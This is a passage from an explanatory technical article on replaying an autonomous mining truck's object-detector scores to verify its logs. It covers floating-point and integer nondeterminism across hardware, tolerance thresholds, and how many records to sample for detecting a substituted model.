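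A match is stronger evidence when the truck recorded the score more precisely. Version 11 might also score this frame at 0.12 to two decimal places, but it's unlikely to give the same 32 bits. If the model outputs its scores as 8-bit codes, there are only 256 possible values, so a single match is weak evidence. Ninety matches in a row are much stronger evidence, provided the scene was changing.

### What a replay needs

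The laboratory needs the compiled file from the truck, because compiling the tested weights again can produce a different program. It also needs the detector's exact input. To save space, the truck could keep the shrunken image that enters the network instead of the full frame. This image takes about 0.3 MB at 320 by 320 pixels in three colours, but the laboratory can't detect a fault in the shrinking by replaying from it.

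Compressing a frame after the detector has scored it is riskier. Cidon, Pergament and colleagues (2020), in *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices*, saved the same photos at three JPEG quality levels. For 7.6 percent of the photos, an image classifier gave the right answer at one level and a wrong answer at another. If the truck has to compress its frames, it should do so before the detector scores them.

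Preprocessing can also affect a model's output. In *Is INT8 Portable?*, Shin (2026) found that changing how images were resized and cropped lowered a classifier's accuracy by 1.07 percentage points, about nine times the loss from converting the model to 8 bits.

A configuration file may not match the settings used at runtime. In *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant*, Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra (2026) configured ONNX Runtime, a common inference library, to use a particular set of arithmetic routines. The library accepted the setting without an error but used its default routines. The truck should therefore log the routines that ran rather than the ones requested.

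Some detectors also carry information from one frame to the next. Suppose the truck smooths its scores with

$$s_n = 0.8\,s_{n-1} + 0.2\,x_n,$$

where $x_n$ is the network's score for frame $n$ and $s_n$ is the value that goes to the brake controller. Replaying one frame gives $x_n$ but not $s_n$. The truck can log every $s_n$, or the laboratory can guess a starting value and replay the preceding frames. An error in the guess shrinks by a fifth with each frame, so after one second, or 30 frames, only about 0.1 percent of it remains. A network with a learned memory may not forget its starting state so predictably, so the truck should save that memory from time to time.

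### Why honest replays disagree

Even with all of this on file, two correct computers can give different scores. Single-precision numbers, the usual 32-bit format, have only 24 significant bits. Near 100,000,000, the numbers that the format can represent are 8 apart, so adding 1 has no effect:

$$(100{,}000{,}000 + 1) - 100{,}000{,}000 = 0$$
$$(100{,}000{,}000 - 100{,}000{,}000) + 1 = 1$$

In a more extreme example from Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, adding the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders produced 102 different totals, although the true total is zero.

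A neural network adds up long lists of products, and the order of addition depends on the hardware. A processor that handles four numbers at a time keeps four subtotals and combines them at the end, while one that handles eight keeps eight. Graphics processors (GPUs) differ in the number and size of their computing units, so they also divide the work differently, as *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) explains. A new library version can change the order even on the same chip.

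Parallel scheduling can even change the result between two runs on one machine. If several cores add to a shared total as they finish, the order of the additions can vary between runs. *Mind the Gap* (2025) reports that one operation on AMD hardware gave three different outputs in 10,000 runs on the same input. Such operations seem to be uncommon in normal inference. Thinking Machines Lab points out that a GPU can repeat a matrix multiplication 1,000 times and get the same bits every time.

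These differences are usually tiny. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra ran a small 32-bit classifier on a Raspberry Pi 5 with two sets of arithmetic routines. For all 1,000 test images, the two sets gave different outputs but the same label. On average, the first 15 of the 23 stored fraction bits agreed, a difference of roughly one part in 30,000. For the truck's score of 0.12, that would be about 0.000004. A verifier who compared only hashes of the outputs would have rejected all 1,000 honest replays, so the truck should log the score itself.

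As with the integer models used in proofs, a tiny difference can change whether the truck brakes if the score is close to the threshold of 0.5. *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment* (2026) describes the same effect in medical image models, where numerical differences matter only when they change the leading answer. In the Raspberry Pi test, the average difference could have changed the decision only for scores within about 0.00002 of 0.5. But the difference was larger for at least one image, where only the first three bits agreed.

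### The same picture on different phones

Cidon and colleagues obtained an often-quoted figure for disagreement between devices by putting five phones in front of a screen in a dark room. The phones photographed the same pictures, and one network classified all the photos. For 14 to 17 percent of the pictures, the network classified at least one phone's photo correctly and at least one incorrectly.

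That experiment mainly tested cameras and image processing. When Cidon and colleagues instead loaded identical image files onto five phones, the disagreement fell to 0.64 percent. Two of the phones had decompressed the same JPEG files into different pixels. With PNG files, the disagreement disappeared. Logging a hash of the decompressed pixels would expose this problem in a replay.

Investigators who park a pickup in the same spot and photograph it again are running a new test, not replaying the original one. Even an untouched phone took two photos of a water bottle, a second apart, that got different labels from the network, "bubble" for one and "water bottle" for the other.

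### When integer models replay exactly

Adding whole numbers gives the same total in any order, as long as the total fits in the space available. In a typical 8-bit network, each product is at most 128 × 127 = 16,256, so a 32-bit total can hold the sum of 131,072 of them. According to Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra, standard image networks stay far below that limit.

Researchers tested two 8-bit image classifiers on two Raspberry Pi models with different processors. For 500 images per classifier, the final outputs on the two devices were identical byte for byte. For 50 of the images, the researchers also compared every intermediate result and found no differences. Running times suggest that the two processors used different instructions, though the researchers didn't confirm this directly.

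Some x86 processors, the type in most PCs, can break this rule. An older instruction adds two products and stores the sum as a 16-bit number, which can't exceed 32,767. The sum 200 × 90 + 210 × 90 should be 36,900, but the processor reduces it to 32,767. The software determines which products are paired, so the order of addition can again affect the result. Newer x86 processors have an instruction that avoids this problem.

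Shin found that 8-bit models can disagree on other hardware too. The table shows how often pairs of processors gave the same label for 1,000 images. Each pair ran the same 8-bit model with the same conversion settings.

| Processors | Integer routines | Same label |
|---|---|---|
| Arm Cortex-A78AE and Cortex-A76 | Same | 1,000 |
| Arm Cortex-A53 and Cortex-A76 | Different | 965 |
| Arm Cortex-A53 and Intel Core i9 | Different | 961 |
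| Arm Cortex-A76 and Intel Core i9 | Different | 958 |
| Arm Cortex-A78AE and NVIDIA Jetson GPU | Different | 961 |

The 32-bit version of the model gave the same 1,000 labels on every pair. Shin attributes the 8-bit disagreements to the step after the addition, when the software scales the 32-bit total back down to 8 bits. If one library computes 24.4999 and another 24.5001, they store 24 and 25. Rounding removes most tiny differences but turns a few into a difference of 1, which may be why the 8-bit model disagreed more often than the 32-bit one. According to Shin, *The Integer Alibi* (2026) traced similar disagreements between language-model runs on one GPU to the same rescaling step.

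Restricting the scaling factors to powers of two had solved the problem on that GPU. When Shin tried it on the Cortex-A76 and the Core i9, agreement fell from 958 to 919 or 869, depending on how the factors were rounded.

The Raspberry Pi results are hard to reconcile with the second row of the table. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra also got identical bytes from a Cortex-A53 and a Cortex-A76 with ONNX Runtime, the library Shin used on both chips. However, their network was much smaller than Shin's, and the library versions differed. Shin also had only one unit of each chip and compared labels, not output bits. Until somebody explains the discrepancy, the safest choice is to replay on the same type of computer as the truck's, with the same software.

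A replay on another company's chip can produce badly wrong outputs. When Shin ran an 8-bit model on a Qualcomm accelerator, the chip did not apply the model's scaling factors. Accuracy fell from 75 percent to 0.5 percent, and the software reported no error.

### Evidence from language models on servers

Much of the recent work on replay concerns language models in data centres. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) cites a test in which 1,000 runs of the same request produced 80 different answers, even though the software always picked the likeliest next token. Thinking Machines Lab found that the main cause was variation in how many requests the server processes together, which affects the order in which it adds numbers. Its solution is to use routines that keep the order fixed for any number of requests. The results can still change with the hardware or the software version.

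A truck that scores one frame at a time always has a group size of one, so this cause shouldn't affect it. If it groups frames from several cameras, it should log the size of each group. Language models also build on their own earlier output, and *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes how a rounding difference in an early token can lead to a completely different chain of reasoning. A detector that treats each frame separately can't accumulate errors this way.

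Results about the chips themselves are more likely to carry over. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) ran a language model ten times on each of seven types of NVIDIA GPU. Results were identical across repeated runs on the same type and across types with the same generation of matrix-multiplication circuits, but differed between generations. If embedded chips behave similarly, the laboratory could use a different type of computer from the truck's, as long as its circuits were of the same generation.

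Rerunning the model on the original chip may be difficult if the truck is ten years old. *Hawkeye* (2026) aims to reproduce the arithmetic of a GPU's matrix circuits bit for bit on an ordinary processor, so that a verifier wouldn't need the original chip.

### Choosing a tolerance

If exact matches aren't possible, the verifier has to decide how large a difference to accept. A simple rule for the truck would flag a record when

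$$|y_{\text{log}} - y_{\text{replay}}| > \tau,$$

where $\tau$ is the tolerance. A small $\tau$ flags honest records, and a large one lets a substituted model pass. Suppose one honest replay in 1,000 exceeds the tolerance. A check of 300 honest records would then raise at least one false alarm 26 percent of the time, so the verifier should look at the number of alarms instead of reacting to the first.

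Karvonen and colleagues' verifier feeds the provider's text through a trusted copy of the model, using the same random numbers. For each token, it measures how far the provider's token scores below the one the trusted copy would have picked, then averages the result over many tokens. They set their threshold by measuring how large this average can get in honest runs on different GPUs.

With false alarms limited to 1 percent, the method detected a model compressed to 4 bits almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Lower precision in the model's working memory typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. For one of the three models, the method could reliably detect a slight change in the randomness setting when the verifier used the same hardware and software as the provider, but not when the honest runs came from different types of GPU.

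Karvonen and colleagues also had to decide which runs counted as honest. Running the same model, one widely used software package differed from the reference about as much as a model with lower-precision memory did. They left that package out of the main comparison because including it would have made the lower-precision memory much harder to detect. A mine inspectorate would likewise have to decide which computers and library versions to allow.

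If the verifier reruns the model on a different chip, comparing only the truck's decisions to brake or not would be a poor test of which build ran. Rane's two 8-bit builds with different calibration samples disagreed on 3.44 percent of decisions, and Shin's honest replays on different hardware disagreed on 3.5 to 4.2 percent. The test images differed, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a verifier could easily mistake the effect of a different chip for that of the wrong build, or the reverse.

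Comparing the model's internal values as well as its outputs provides more information per frame. With compressed internal values, Karvonen and colleagues needed only two tokens to detect the 4-bit model. A truck that logged 32 such values per frame, at 4 bytes each, would add about 330 MB a day to its log. *TAO* (2025) sets a separate tolerance for each operation in the network instead of one for the final output, which leaves less room for undetected errors.

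Any tolerance lets a dishonest manufacturer make small changes to logged scores. With $\tau=0.01$, it could change a score from 0.505 to 0.495, turning a detection into a miss, and the record would still pass. A verifier should therefore treat scores within $\tau$ of the braking threshold as undecided. A change from 0.12 to 0.91 would be far outside any reasonable tolerance.

### How many records to replay

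The inspectorate can't replay every record routinely, so it would probably pick some at random. If a fraction $p$ of the records is false and each false record fails its replay, the chance of finding at least one in $n$ replays is

$$P = 1-(1-p)^n.$$

With $p=0.01$ and $n=300$, this gives $1-0.99^{300}$, or about 95 percent. The truck can send only 75 full frames a day, so collecting 300 would take four days. The truck must also commit to its log before the inspectorate picks the records. Otherwise, someone could falsify only the records that the inspectorate won't check.

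Replaying a random sample of decisions works well for detecting a model substitution that affects the whole log. Suppose a truck runs the wrong build all the time and, as in Rane's test, 3.44 percent of its decisions differ from the right build's. If honest replays match exactly, 86 random replays have a 95 percent chance of revealing the substitution. If the truck runs the wrong build for only one hour a day, 300 replays have a 35 percent chance.

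If one record among 2.6 million is false, 300 random replays have about a 0.01 percent chance of finding it. Raising that chance to 95 percent would require replaying about 2.46 million records, which would take a computer like the truck's almost 23 hours. After a collision, however, investigators already know which 90 records are in dispute, and they can replay those if the frames still exist.
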